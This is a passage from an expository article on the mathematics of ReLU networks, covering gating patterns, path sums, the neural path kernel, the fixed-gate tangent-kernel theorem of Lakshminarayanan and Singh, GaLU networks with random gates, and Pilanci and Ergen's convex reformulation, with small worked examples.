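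This is a practical problem for anyone who searches for an input by following the gradient, for example to find a small change to an image that fools a classifier. In *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, Yu and Gao (2024) point out that one cannot predict from input gradients how the gates will change, even locally. They rewrite the network with the gates as separate variables, so that the output has a derivative with respect to each gate. For A, the derivative with respect to the gate of $h_2$ is −1, so closing that gate and keeping everything else fixed would raise the output from 2 to 3.

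But $h_2$ can't turn off while everything else stays fixed. It turns off only when $x_1$ is no larger than $x_2$, and lowering $x_1$ that far also lowers $h_1$. In the run above, the output fell. Yu and Gao therefore add a penalty for gates that are inconsistent with the pre-activations, and they report better results than with plain gradient steps on adversarial attacks, image reconstruction and reinforcement learning.

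### Different gates, one map

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere. Only the first unit is on for $x = 3$, and only the second for $x = -3$. Each unit has one path, and both paths have the value 1, because the second unit's input and output weights are both −1. The two inputs therefore have the same affine map but share no active path. Merging regions with nearly equal maps would group these two inputs together.

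The number of regions that share a map depends partly on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) collects the definitions used in the literature. Some papers count activation regions, others count closed connected regions, and one defines activation regions but disregards those of low dimension. In the small network, inputs such as (2, 0) have both first-layer units on and both second-layer units off. This sixth pattern occurs only on a half-line, so the network has five or six regions, depending on whether low-dimensional regions count.

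The path description also fails to distinguish some gating patterns. The inputs (2, 0) and (−2, 1) have no active paths, so their neural path features are both zero, even though $h_1$ and $h_2$ are on for one input and off for the other. Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe these features as encoding the gates without loss of information, but for a nonzero input that is guaranteed only if every hidden layer has at least one unit on.

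There is a good case for ignoring differences that leave the map unchanged. Armenta (2026) proves in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that, away from region boundaries, the collapsed map depends only on the function the network computes near the input, so two networks that agree near an input have the same map there even if their depths or widths differ. This lets Armenta compare a ResNet-152 with a DenseNet-121 on the same image without matching their units. At a boundary, however, networks that compute the same function can have different maps. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 1$ computes $x$, but at $x = 1$ both its gates are off, so its map there is the constant 1 rather than $x$.

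Path descriptions can differ between networks that compute the same function. In another of Armenta's examples, two networks with two hidden units each both output $3x$ for positive $x$, but one has path values 1 and 2, and the other has 1.5 and 1.5. The number of active paths can also change. If we replace $h_1$ with two copies, each with half the outgoing weights, A has six active paths instead of four and the same outputs. We can also create as much cancellation as we like, without changing any output, by adding two identical units with opposite outgoing weights. Path counts and cancellation are therefore properties of a particular network rather than of the function it computes, though they still matter for understanding or editing that network.

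### What different regions share

The maps of A and B, (0, 2) and (1, 1), differ in both entries, and the numbers alone don't show that they are related. The path sums show that both of B's active paths are also active for A, which has two more through $h_2$.

In general, suppose that two neighbouring regions differ in the gate of one unit. Every path through that unit consists of a route in and a route out. The difference between the two maps is therefore a product,

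$$M - M' = u\,w^\top,$$

where $w$ holds the coefficients of the unit's pre-activation in terms of the input, and $u$ holds the effect of the unit's output on each network output. All the rows of the difference are multiples of the one vector $w$. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses this fact to recover a network's weights from its outputs. For A and B, $w$ = (1, −1) and $u$ = −1, which gives (−1, 1), the difference between (0, 2) and (1, 1).

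Switching one gate can thus change every entry of the map while leaving most paths unchanged. In the previous section's MNIST network, if 64 of the 128 units in each layer are on, turning one off removes only 1/64 of the active paths.

The inputs that activate one path form a union of activation regions. Lorik and colleagues argue that these path regions are better than activation regions for studying what a network learns, partly because there are fewer of them. The MNIST network has $128^4$, or about 270 million, sequences of hidden units, compared with $2^{512}$ conceivable gating patterns. Most of those patterns may never occur, but a standard result that Hanin and Rolnick cite implies that, with 784 inputs and typical weights, the 128 units of the first layer alone produce all $2^{128}$ of their patterns, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The counting argument therefore holds for the whole input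 space, but not for every part of it. In a two-dimensional slice, Hanin and Rolnick's rule of half the square of the number of units gives only about 131,000 activation regions, fewer than the number of paths.

Path regions pay for this with more complicated shapes, such as the two separate intervals in Lorik and colleagues' example. One way to build such a path is to feed four first-layer units into a unit with the pre-activation

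$$q(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) - 0.5 .$$

This function rises above zero at 0.5, peaks at 1, falls below zero at 1.5, and then repeats the same shape shifted right by 2. The path through $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and this second unit is therefore active exactly on the intervals (0.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 3.5). These intervals contain four activation regions, because first-layer gates switch at 1 and at 3. If the network outputs the second unit's activation unchanged, its slope in the four regions is 1, −1, 1 and −1. The path has the value 1 in all four regions, so the changes in slope come from the other active paths.

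### Splitting a change between gates and values

Between A and B the output falls from 2 to 1.5. It is natural to ask how much of this fall of 0.5 comes from the gates and how much from the values passing through them. To answer, we need to run the network with the gates of one input and the coordinates of another. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) defines such a network formally, with its gates frozen to a chosen pattern and evaluated at any input. For A and B there are four combinations:

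| | Coordinates of A | Coordinates of B |
|---|---|---|
| Gates of A | 2 | 2 |
| Gates of B | 3 | 1.5 |

The split between the value part and the gate part depends on whether we change the coordinates or the gates first. If we change the coordinates first and hold A's gates, the output stays at 2, then falls to 1.5 when the gates change, so the value part is 0 and the gate part is −0.5, the entire fall. If we change the gates first, the output rises to 3, then falls to 1.5 when the coordinates change, so the gate part is +1 and the value part is −1.5.

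The two orders give different splits for only one path, the one from $x_1$ through $h_2$ and $a$. Its term goes from −2 to 0 because its starting coordinate changes and its gate shuts. If the coordinate changes first, the term rises by 1.5 to −0.5, and the gate removes the remaining −0.5. If the gate shuts first, it removes all of the −2, and the coordinate change contributes 0. When only the coordinate or only the gates change for a path, both orders give the same split.

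Economists have long known this problem from a method that splits a gap between groups, such as the wage gap between men and women, into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics relate to the outcome. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) explains that there is a joint effect of changing both factors, and each version of the method assigns it to one of them. For A and B, changing only the coordinates gives 0, changing only the gates gives +1, and the joint effect, which is assigned to whichever factor changes second, is −1.5.

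Reversed signs also occur in real data. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) split the gap in hospital deaths between male and female intensive-care patients into two parts, using 139 subsets of one dataset. At least one of the two parts changed sign with the reference group in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Of these reversals, 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to always report both directions.

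A common remedy is to average over the two orders, which gives the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit. For a product of two factors, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) shows that each factor's share is its change multiplied by the average of the other factor. For A and B, this gives +0.25 to the gates and −0.75 to the values. These add up to −0.5, but the average doesn't show that the gate part was negative in one order and positive in the other.

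Another reasonable method is to move continuously from A to B and add up the small changes. It attributes none of the fall in output to the gates. $h_2$ is passing on zero when it shuts, so the switch itself doesn't change the output. The whole fall comes from $x_1$ moving from 1 to 0.5 with a coefficient of 1. Path contributions, as Liu and colleagues define them, accumulate this way.

The gate part of one change in a four-unit network is −0.5, +1, +0.25 or 0, depending on the method. A claim that gates account for some percentage of a change has no definite meaning unless its author specifies the reference and the order. The network also never computes the mixed combinations. With A's gates and B's coordinates, $h_2$ would output −0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU unit. Experiments that train one network with learned gates and another with random gates avoid both problems, because each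 is a complete working network. They measure the effect of replacing the gates under a particular way of training the values, rather than a share of a total.

A path's importance also depends on which other paths are active. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that computes $a + b - ab$ from inputs $a$ and $b$, where each input has a direct path and a path through the product. Switching off $a$'s path through the product in the full model removes $-ab$ from the output, but adding that path to a model with all the others switched off changes nothing. The path's contribution is the average of these two effects, $-ab/2$. For the 100 strongest paths of their MNIST unit, they measured the effect of removing each path while varying which other first-layer units were at their baseline. The contributions came close to these effects, and the difference between the two was often far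 smaller than the variation in the effects as the state of the other units changed.

### Objections to reading a network path by path

Nobody can read billions of paths, but many questions don't require it. The path-counting trick from the previous section also works for active paths alone, and *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (2024) uses such counts to analyse networks. Liu and colleagues developed a search for the strongest paths. They first work backward from the output to compute, for each unit, the largest product that any route from it to the output could have. This gives an upper limit for every partly built path, and the search always extends the path with the highest limit. Once the path with the highest limit is complete, no unexplored path can be stronger. In 11 minutes on a laptop, the search found the strongest 100,000 of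 about $10^{28}$ paths in a network with 12 hidden layers, but it needed 80 gigabytes of memory and isn't guaranteed to stay fast on larger networks.

The strongest paths can still be numerous. In Liu and colleagues' network with three hidden layers, less than 0.1% of the paths account for half of the output, compared with close to 10% of the units in a layer. They conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. That is true of the fractions, but 0.1% of 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is 13 units. Grouping the paths leaves far fewer items to examine. In a model of the mouse retina, they grouped paths by the channels they pass through, which left 256 groups. For one cell at one moment, three of these groups nearly reproduced the pattern of light the cell was responding to, with a correlation of 0.95.

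A deeper objection is that gates in later layers depend on values in earlier ones. For A, unit $a$ is on because $h_1 - h_2 = 3 - 1$ is positive. If the weight from $h_2$ to $a$ were −4 instead of −1, the pre-activation would be −1 and $a$ would be off. The path sum is still exact for a trained network, because its weights are fixed. But we can't use it to work out what would happen if the gates stayed the same and the values changed, or the reverse. To do that, we would have to give the gates their own weights.

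Finally, knowing which gates are open doesn't explain why they are open. In the first layer, each gate opens under a fixed condition on the input, such as $x_1 > x_2$ for $h_2$. Deeper in the network, the condition depends on earlier gates. Unit $a$ opens when $x_2 > 0$ if both first-layer units are on, and when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ if only $h_1$ is. One can always compute the condition once the earlier gates are known. In an image classifier, though, it is an inequality over hundreds of pixel values, and finding out whether it corresponds to anything a person would recognize in the image takes separate work.

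## The neural path kernel: comparing inputs by the paths they share

It can be hard to say what opens a gate deep in a network, but it is easy to check whether the gate is open for two inputs at once. Lakshminarayanan and Singh build a measure of similarity from such checks. Their neural path kernel, or NPK, is the inner product of the two inputs' neural path features:

$$H(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle = \sum_p x_{i(p)}\, x'_{i(p)}\, \alpha_p(x)\, \alpha_p(x') .$$

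A path adds to this sum only if it is active for both inputs.

### Counting shared paths without listing them

Take a fully connected network without biases, and group the paths by the input coordinate where they start. Whether a path is active depends only on its hidden units, so the same number of shared active paths starts at every coordinate. Call this number $\Lambda(x,x')$. The paths that start at coordinate $i$ together contribute $x_i x'_i \Lambda(x,x')$, and adding up the coordinates gives

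$$H(x,x') = (x \cdot x')\, \Lambda(x,x') .$$

To pick a shared active path from a given coordinate, one picks a unit in each hidden layer that is on for both inputs. Any combination of picks gives a path, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The count is therefore a product over the hidden layers:

$$\Lambda(x,x') = \prod_{l=1}^{L} n_l(x,x'), \qquad n_l(x,x') = \sum_k g_{l,k}(x)\, g_{l,k}(x') .$$

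The MNIST network has 210 billion paths to each output, but computing the kernel for a pair of inputs takes only one inner product and four counts of at most 128 units each.

In the eight-path network, input A = (2, 1) has gates (1, 1) in the first layer and (1, 0) in the second. Input B = (0.5, 1) has gates (1, 0) in both layers, and input C = (2, −3) has gates (0, 1) in both.

| Pair | Inner product | Shared units, layer 1 | Shared units, layer 2 | $\Lambda$ | Kernel |
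|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| B, B | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| C, C | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The features listed earlier give the same numbers. For example, the feature vectors of A and B, (2, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), have the inner product 1 + 1 = 2. The inputs A and C have a positive inner product and both turn on $h_2$, but A's signal leaves $h_2$ through $a$ and C's leaves through $b$. They share no complete path, so their kernel value is 0.

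The kernel grows with the size of the inputs and with the number of active paths. We can remove both effects by computing each input's kernel with itself, multiplying the two values, and dividing the original kernel by the square root of that product. For A and B this gives 2/√12.5, or about 0.57. This is lower than the cosine of the angle between them, 0.8, because A has twice as many active paths as B.

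Biases add paths that start inside the network. First-layer biases change $x \cdot x'$ to $x \cdot x' + 1$, and biases in a later layer add the product of the shared counts from that layer onwards to the kernel.

The formula contains no path values, so the kernel can differ for inputs that have the same collapsed affine map. In the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the inputs 3 and −3 have the same map but a kernel of 0. The kernel also depends on how a network implements its function. Splitting $h_1$ into two copies, as in the previous section, leaves every output unchanged but raises the kernel of A and B from 2 to 4 and their normalized similarity from 0.57 to 0.65.

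### Splitting the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one input affects the output at another, depends on both gates and values. The path sum separates them. Since the gates are constant except where they switch, the gradient of $f(x) = \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$ comes only from $v$. With $J$ again the matrix of derivatives of the path values with respect to the weights, the gradient is $J^\top \phi(x)$, and so

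$$K(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\, V\, \phi(x'), \qquad V = JJ^\top .$$

Lakshminarayanan and Singh call $V$ the value tangent kernel. It has one row and one column per path. It depends only on the weights, so a deep linear network with the same weights, in which every gate is always on, has the same $V$. The entry for two paths is a sum over the weights they share. Each shared weight contributes the product of the other weights on the first path times the product of the other weights on the second, and the entry is 0 if the paths share no weights.

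All the weights in the eight-path network are 1 or −1. Each path has three weights, and each contributes 1 to the path's diagonal entry, which is therefore 3. If $V$ had only these diagonal entries, the tangent kernel would be exactly three times the neural path kernel. The actual values differ because of the entries for pairs of different paths:

| Pair | Three times the neural path kernel | Tangent kernel |
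|---|---|---|
| A, A | 30 | 24 |
| A, B | 6 | 9.5 |
| A, C | 0 | −1 |

The −1 for A and C comes from the first layer. A's and C's active paths through $h_2$ share the weights into $h_2$, although they share no complete path. Changing those weights to raise the output at A therefore slightly lowers it at C.

*A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization* (2021) makes the same split and, like Lebeurrier and colleagues, calls $V$ the path kernel. Computing $V$ requires no data, so the paper uses it to approximate how a network will train and to decide which weights to remove before training. *Finding Lottery Tickets in Vision Models via Data-driven Spectral Foresight Pruning* (2024) warns that leaving out the data-dependent factor can be misleading, and bases its pruning on both factors.

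Lakshminarayanan and Singh also prove an inequality that shows why the gates matter for training. For any set of inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel's Gram matrix is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the NPK's Gram matrix times the largest eigenvalue of $V$. When the tangent kernel's matrix has a very small eigenvalue, gradient descent barely changes some combination of the outputs. For example, a network is hard to train to give very different outputs for two inputs with nearly the same path features. The input (−2, 1) in the eight-path network is an extreme case. It turns both first-layer units off, so its path features are all zero and no small change to the weights can change the output.

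### The fixed-gate theorem

The main theorem of Lakshminarayanan and Singh describes a network whose gates come from outside and stay fixed while its own weights, the value weights, are trained. It makes three assumptions:

- The gates don't change.
- Each value weight starts as $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, independently of the other weights and of the gates.
- The width $w$ goes to infinity, with $\sigma$ shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{w}$.

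For a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers, the tangent kernel at the start of training then approaches a multiple of the neural path kernel:

$$K(x,x') \;\to\; (L+1)\, \sigma^{2L}\, H(x,x') .$$

The factor $L+1$ is the number of weights on a path. If half the units in each layer are on, choosing $\sigma = \sqrt{2/w}$ makes $\sigma^{2L}\Lambda(x,x)$ about 1.

The proof splits $K = \sum_{p,q} \phi_p(x)\, V_{pq}\, \phi_q(x')$ into terms with $p = q$ and terms with $p \neq q$. When $p = q$, each of the path's $L+1$ weights contributes the squared product of the $L$ others, which is $\sigma^{2L}$ because every weight has size $\sigma$. The $p = q$ terms add up to the right-hand side of the theorem.

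A cross term comes from two different paths that share a weight. Since the paths differ, they also use different weights in at least one other layer. Each of those two weights appears only once in the product, and its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the product averages to zero. This requires the gates to be independent of the value weights. Otherwise the path features would depend on the same signs, and we could not average over the signs separately.

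The entry for A and C shows this cancellation on a small scale. If we keep the gates of the eight-path network and draw the signs of its weights at random, the tangent kernel of A and C equals 1 half the time and −1 the other half. No single draw gives 0, but the average is 0, which matches the theorem.

The kernel of a single network must therefore also stay close to the average. To prove this, Lakshminarayanan and Singh bound its variance by a constant times $(L+1)^3/w$. The variance involves products over four paths. Apart from the combinations already counted in the squared average, the only ones with a nonzero average come from two paths that meet at a hidden unit and swap their remaining segments. In a layer of width $w$, only a fraction $1/w$ of path pairs meet, so these combinations become rare as the network widens.

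The bound is weak for realistic network sizes. With four hidden layers of 128 units, the constants in the proof give a bound larger than the square of the largest value the average kernel can take. The actual variation may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that at this size.

The theorem describes only the start of training. To cover the rest, Lakshminarayanan and Singh rely on earlier results showing that the tangent kernel of a very wide network barely changes as it trains. Training the values is then a kernel method with the NPK, and a training step on one input does not change the network's output for any input that shares no active path with it.

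### Shared weights in real ReLU networks

An ordinary ReLU network violates the independence assumption because the same weights set its gates and values. A reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS therefore objected that the theorem applies to "a hypothetical setting". The reviewer also found it "rather obvious" that active sub-networks are fundamental, since they distinguish a ReLU network from a linear one, and thought the paper explained exactly how they are fundamental only under the strong assumption of independence.

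Lakshminarayanan and Singh replied that fixing the gates is a mild assumption because activations in very wide networks change only by about $1/\sqrt{w}$ during training. Once the gates are fixed, they argued, it is natural to draw the values independently. They added that this independence is exact when one copies the gates of a trained network and trains new values from scratch. The reviewer was satisfied and raised the paper's score.

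The $1/\sqrt{w}$ argument is a good reason to treat the gates as fixed, but not to treat them as independent of the values. With one hidden layer, we can calculate the effect of independence. We take two unit-length inputs at an angle $\theta$, draw the hidden weights from a normal distribution, and scale the kernel so that each of the two weight layers contributes 1 when the inputs are identical. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden weights contribute $\cos\theta\,(1 - \theta/\pi)$ whether or not the gates are independent of the values. The factor in brackets is the share of the units active for one input that are also active for the other.

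The output weights contribute the same amount if the gates are independent. In a ReLU network they contribute $\sin\theta/\pi$ more, because a ReLU unit that is on for both inputs outputs two positive numbers, whose product is positive. A unit with an independent gate can output a positive number for one input and a negative one for the other, so their product is negative.

| Angle between the inputs | Independent gates | ReLU |
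|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.32 |
| 120° | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

At 90°, the NPK is zero because the inner product is zero, but the ReLU network's tangent kernel is 16% of its value for identical inputs. The same calculation, applied layer by layer, gives 29% for four hidden layers. The theorem therefore doesn't give the tangent kernel of an ordinary ReLU network, even at infinite width. Lakshminarayanan and Singh write that the earlier kernel "essentially becomes" theirs, but this is true only when the values are independent of the gates. The difference may matter little for accuracy. In their experiments with frozen random gates, a convolutional network reached about 67% on CIFAR-10 whether its values started equal to the weights behind the gates or independent of them.

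The extra term comes from training the output weights. If we freeze them at $\pm c$ and train only the hidden layer, the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is exactly $c^2$ times the NPK at any width. *Fixing the NTK* (2023) proves the related result that a gated network and a reparameterized ReLU network with one hidden layer have the same tangent kernel at infinite width. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses a model of this type, with the gates and output weights frozen at their starting values, to study networks that learn a series of tasks.

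A fixed-gate model can sometimes describe a ReLU network whose gates can change during training. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) compares the two on a simple classification task that can be varied from linearly separable to linearly inseparable. The paper chooses two sets of gates suited to the task and calculates how a linear network would learn with each. A simulated ReLU network with 128 hidden units followed the loss curve of whichever gated network learned faster. The method works because a person can guess useful gates for such a simple task. For an image classifier, nobody knows useful gates in advance, and training changes both the gates and the kernel.

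Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether learning path features is just ordinary feature learning under a different measure. Lakshminarayanan and Singh answered that a network with frozen random gates still learns features in its hidden layers, but generalizes worse than one with learned gates. The theorem assumes fixed gates, so it can't settle this question.

### Finite width

The theorem needs infinitely many units, but a trained network's gates come from layers of finite width. To meet this requirement, Lakshminarayanan and Singh make the value network $m$ times as wide and use each gate $m$ times. Every layer's shared count then grows by a factor of $m$, and dividing $\sigma^2$ by $m$ cancels this growth. As $m$ goes to infinity, the tangent kernel approaches the same multiple of the original network's NPK. The theorem therefore applies to the gates of any trained network, as long as the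 values are trained in an infinitely wide network.

If the value network is also finite, the NPK may no longer describe training, because paths share weights. Lorik and colleagues point out that learning with fixed gates would be exactly linear if every path had its own adjustable constant. The kernel would then be $\Lambda$, the number of shared active hidden-unit sequences, at any width. But a real network has far fewer weights than paths, so it can't adjust the constants independently.

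Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, worked out what happens at finite width for a simpler kind of network. Each layer has $M$ fixed gates, which all its units share, and each unit has a separate weight vector for each gate. At infinite width, the kernel is proportional to

$$(x \cdot x') \left( \frac{g(x) \cdot g(x')}{M} \right)^{L},$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of gates. This has the same form as the NPK, with the same shared count in every layer. It describes how the outputs for two inputs vary together when the weights are random. With fixed gates and independent weights, this covariance is also a multiple of the NPK, because the cross terms average to zero as before.

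At finite width, training changes the kernel even though the gates stay fixed. Li and Sompolinsky let the width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. For one hidden layer, the overlap $g(x) \cdot g(x')$ becomes $g(x)^\top U g(x')$, where the matrix $U$ depends on the training data. Each entry of $U$ is the average product of the output weights attached to two gates, so gates useful for the task get more weight in the kernel.

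To test this, they divided the input coordinates into five groups, gave each gate only one group as input, and trained the network to imitate a ReLU network. When the imitated network used all five groups about equally, wider networks generalized better. When it relied mainly on one group, training amplified the gates that received that group, and narrower networks did better. The equations describe weights drawn from a Bayesian posterior rather than found by gradient descent, but simulations with gradient descent showed the same trends.

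This complicates experiments that freeze a network's gates and train new values. A finite value network can learn which gates to rely on, so its accuracy depends on more than the NPK of the frozen gates.

### Depth multiplies similarities

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) point out that $n_l/w$, the fraction of a layer's units that are on for both inputs, is itself a kernel. This fraction is a more reliable average in wider layers, and each additional layer multiplies the product by its own fraction. Joining the gates of all layers into one long list would instead give a sum of the layer kernels.

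The product separates inputs more sharply than the sum does. Suppose every input turns on 64 of the 128 units in each of four hidden layers. If one pair of inputs shares 48 of these units in every layer and another pair shares 32, their normalized sums are 0.75 and 0.5, while their normalized products are about 0.32 and 0.06. The product is also zero if two inputs share no active units in any one layer, no matter how many they share in the others.

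In their 2020 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested the effect of depth by training a network to memorize 200 random numbers. The input was always 1, so the items differed only in their gates, which were random and fixed. Each gate was on with probability ½, independently for every item. When the kernel is scaled so that an item's average similarity with itself is 1, the average similarity between two different items is $(1/2)^L$.

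With one hidden layer, this similarity is 0.5, and the largest eigenvalue of the average Gram matrix is 201 times the smallest. With seven hidden layers, the similarity is less than 0.01 and the ratio is 2.6, so gradient descent should learn all combinations of the 200 numbers at similar speeds. But as depth grows, the kernel of an actual network deviates more from the average. At a width of 25, training got faster with depth up to seven hidden layers, then slower. At a width of 500, it got faster up to eleven hidden layers and was slower with fifteen and nineteen.

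Because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, one can assign the gates of one layer to another without changing the kernel, as long as the values are trained with the new arrangement. Feeding a constant 1 into the value network changes only the inner product of the inputs, so the gates still distinguish the inputs. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) tried both changes together with four architectures in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, and test accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

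### Convolution and skip connections

The 2021 paper extends the theorem to convolutional networks that end in global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. The paper calls this result rotation invariance, but "rotation" means shifting a one-dimensional input along its coordinates, with the end wrapping around to the start.

The feature of each bundle of paths is a sum over starting positions, and multiplying two such sums compares every position of one input with every position of the other. If we group these comparisons by the distance $r$ between the positions, the kernel becomes

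$$H(x,x') = \sum_{r} \sum_i x_i\, (S_r x')_i\, \Lambda_i(x, S_r x'),$$

apart from a constant factor due to averaging. $S_r x'$ is the second input shifted by $r$ positions, and $\Lambda_i$ is the number of shared active paths from coordinate $i$. This number can now differ between coordinates, because an input coordinate connects only to nearby positions in the next layer.

For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and a single filter that multiplies each position by 1. Their ordinary inner product is 0, but one of the three shifts turns the second input into the first, so the sum over shifts is 1, the same as for the first input with itself. Shifting either input only reorders the terms of the sum, because the gates shift with the input.

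Lakshminarayanan and Singh acknowledge that others had already shown this invariance for the tangent kernel. Their own contribution is a formula that shows the role of the gates. They suggest that the invariance explains why pooling improves image classifiers. This is plausible, since moving an object within a photograph rarely changes the label, but the theorem doesn't test it. The invariance is only approximate for most image networks, because they pad the edges of an image instead of wrapping it around.

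Skip connections turn the product into a sum of products. Because the path features of the $2^b$ sub-networks are joined end to end, the kernel of the whole network is the sum of the sub-networks' kernels. For fully connected blocks of depth $m$, the tangent kernel approaches

$$\sum_{\mathcal J} c_{\mathcal J}\, H_{\mathcal J}(x,x'), \qquad c_{\mathcal J} = (i+2)\,m\,\sigma^{2((i+2)m-1)},$$

where $\mathcal J$ is a set of $i$ skippable blocks that the paths go through, and the 2 counts the blocks that every path must cross. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe this limit as a constant times the residual network's NPK, but the constant differs between sub-networks of different lengths. Longer sub-networks get more weight because their paths contain more trainable weights.

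If two inputs share no active unit in one layer of a plain network, their kernel is zero. If this happens in a skippable block, only the half of the sub-networks that go through the block contribute nothing to the kernel. Lakshminarayanan and Singh use this to explain an earlier finding that removing one layer from a trained residual network barely affects its accuracy, while removing one from VGG ruins it. The explanation is suggestive, but the theorem concerns training new values under fixed gates. Removing a layer from a trained network also changes the signals that set the later gates, which the kernel formula doesn't include.

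## Networks that give gates and values separate weights

The fixed-gate theorem needs gates that don't depend on the value weights, and an ordinary ReLU unit can't provide them because it has only one weight vector. Researchers have built several kinds of network that can, which differ mainly in where the gates come from.

### Random gates and trained values

Fiat and colleagues gave each unit two weight vectors, $u$ for the gate and $w$ for the value. They called the result a gated linear unit, or GaLU:

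$$g_{u,w}(x) = \mathbf{1}[u \cdot x > 0]\,(w \cdot x).$$

If $u = w$, this is a ReLU unit. If $u = (0,1)$ and $w = (1,0)$, the unit outputs $x_1$ whenever $x_2$ is positive, which no single ReLU unit can do. The output is discontinuous because it jumps from 0 to $x_1$ as $x_2$ crosses zero.

Gradient descent can't train $u$, because a tiny change in $u$ almost never switches a gate. Fiat and colleagues therefore draw each $u$ at random before training and freeze it. With one hidden layer of $k$ units and output weights $\alpha_j$, the network computes

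$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[u_j \cdot x > 0]\;(\alpha_j w_j) \cdot x .$$

Only the product $\alpha_j w_j$ matters, so we can treat it as one trainable vector. The network then makes $k$ copies of the input, sets a copy to zero if its gate is off, and fits a linear function to the resulting $kd$ numbers, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Training is therefore a convex problem for any convex loss, including the squared error, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

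Memorizing $m$ examples now means solving $m$ linear equations in $kd$ unknowns. For arbitrary labels, this takes at least $m/d$ units. Fiat and colleagues proved that random gates come close to this minimum. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere and $m$ lies between $d$ and a constant times $d^2$, a constant times $(m/d)\log m$ units are enough, with high probability. The best result they cite for ReLU networks needs about $m^2/d$ units. For 10,000 examples with 100 coordinates, ignoring constants and logarithms, that result needs a million units, compared with 100 for random gates.

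This gap is in the proofs rather than in the networks. Fiat and colleagues trained both kinds of network on random inputs and labels, and both needed about $m/d$ units to bring the error below 0.01. Proofs for ReLU networks require such large widths because they must show that the weights, and so the gates, barely move during training. Proofs for networks with frozen gates can skip this step because the gates are fixed.

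ReLU networks did better than GaLU networks when there were too few units to memorize all the labels. For random labels with variance 1, the theory predicts a squared error of about $1 - kd/m$ for GaLU, and the experiments agreed. The ReLU networks had a lower error, but never below $1 - 2kd/m$. With 25 units in the example above, the error is about 0.75 for GaLU and at least 0.5 for ReLU. Training the gates therefore helped at most as much as doubling the number of units.

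ReLU and GaLU networks performed similarly on linearly separable data, MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with ReLU slightly ahead. Both were at chance on parity, where the label depends on whether the number of −1s among 100 coordinates is even. Fiat and colleagues also proved that the best GaLU network with random gates does nearly as well as the best ReLU network whose hidden weights stay close to their random starting values. This is largely because keeping the weights close to those values leaves the ReLU network's gates almost fixed, like the GaLU network's.

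These tasks may be too easy to show how much learned gates help. In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiments on CIFAR-10, the same convolutional architecture reached 67% accuracy with random gates and 80% with ReLUs. Fiat and colleagues don't recommend GaLU as a replacement for ReLU, and note that using one weight vector for both gate and value steers training in a better direction on some problems.

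### Listing every possible gate

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) list all the gates instead of drawing them at random. This turns the training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer into an exact convex problem.

Their lists differ from the gating patterns above. A gating pattern covers all the units for one input, while each of their lists covers all $m$ training inputs for one unit. Not every combination of on and off can occur. Take the three inputs from the eight-path network, A = (2, 1), B = (0.5, 1) and C = (2, −3). A is a sum of positive multiples of B and C, so a unit without a bias that is on for both B and C must also be on for A, and one that is off for both must be off for A. This leaves six of the eight conceivable lists. In general, if $r$ is the rank of the matrix of training inputs, the number of lists $P$ satisfies

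$$P \le 2\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m-1}{j}.$$

Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with list $i$ on its diagonal. The matrix $X$ holds the training inputs as rows, and $y$ holds their labels. Each list gets two value vectors, $w_i^+$ for a unit that adds to the output and $w_i^-$ for a unit that subtracts from it. The convex problem is to minimize

$$\tfrac12 \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{P} D_i X (w_i^+ - w_i^-) - y \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{P} \big( \|w_i^+\| + \|w_i^-\| \big)$$

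subject to

$$(2D_i - I)\,X w_i^+ \ge 0, \qquad (2D_i - I)\,X w_i^- \ge 0 .$$

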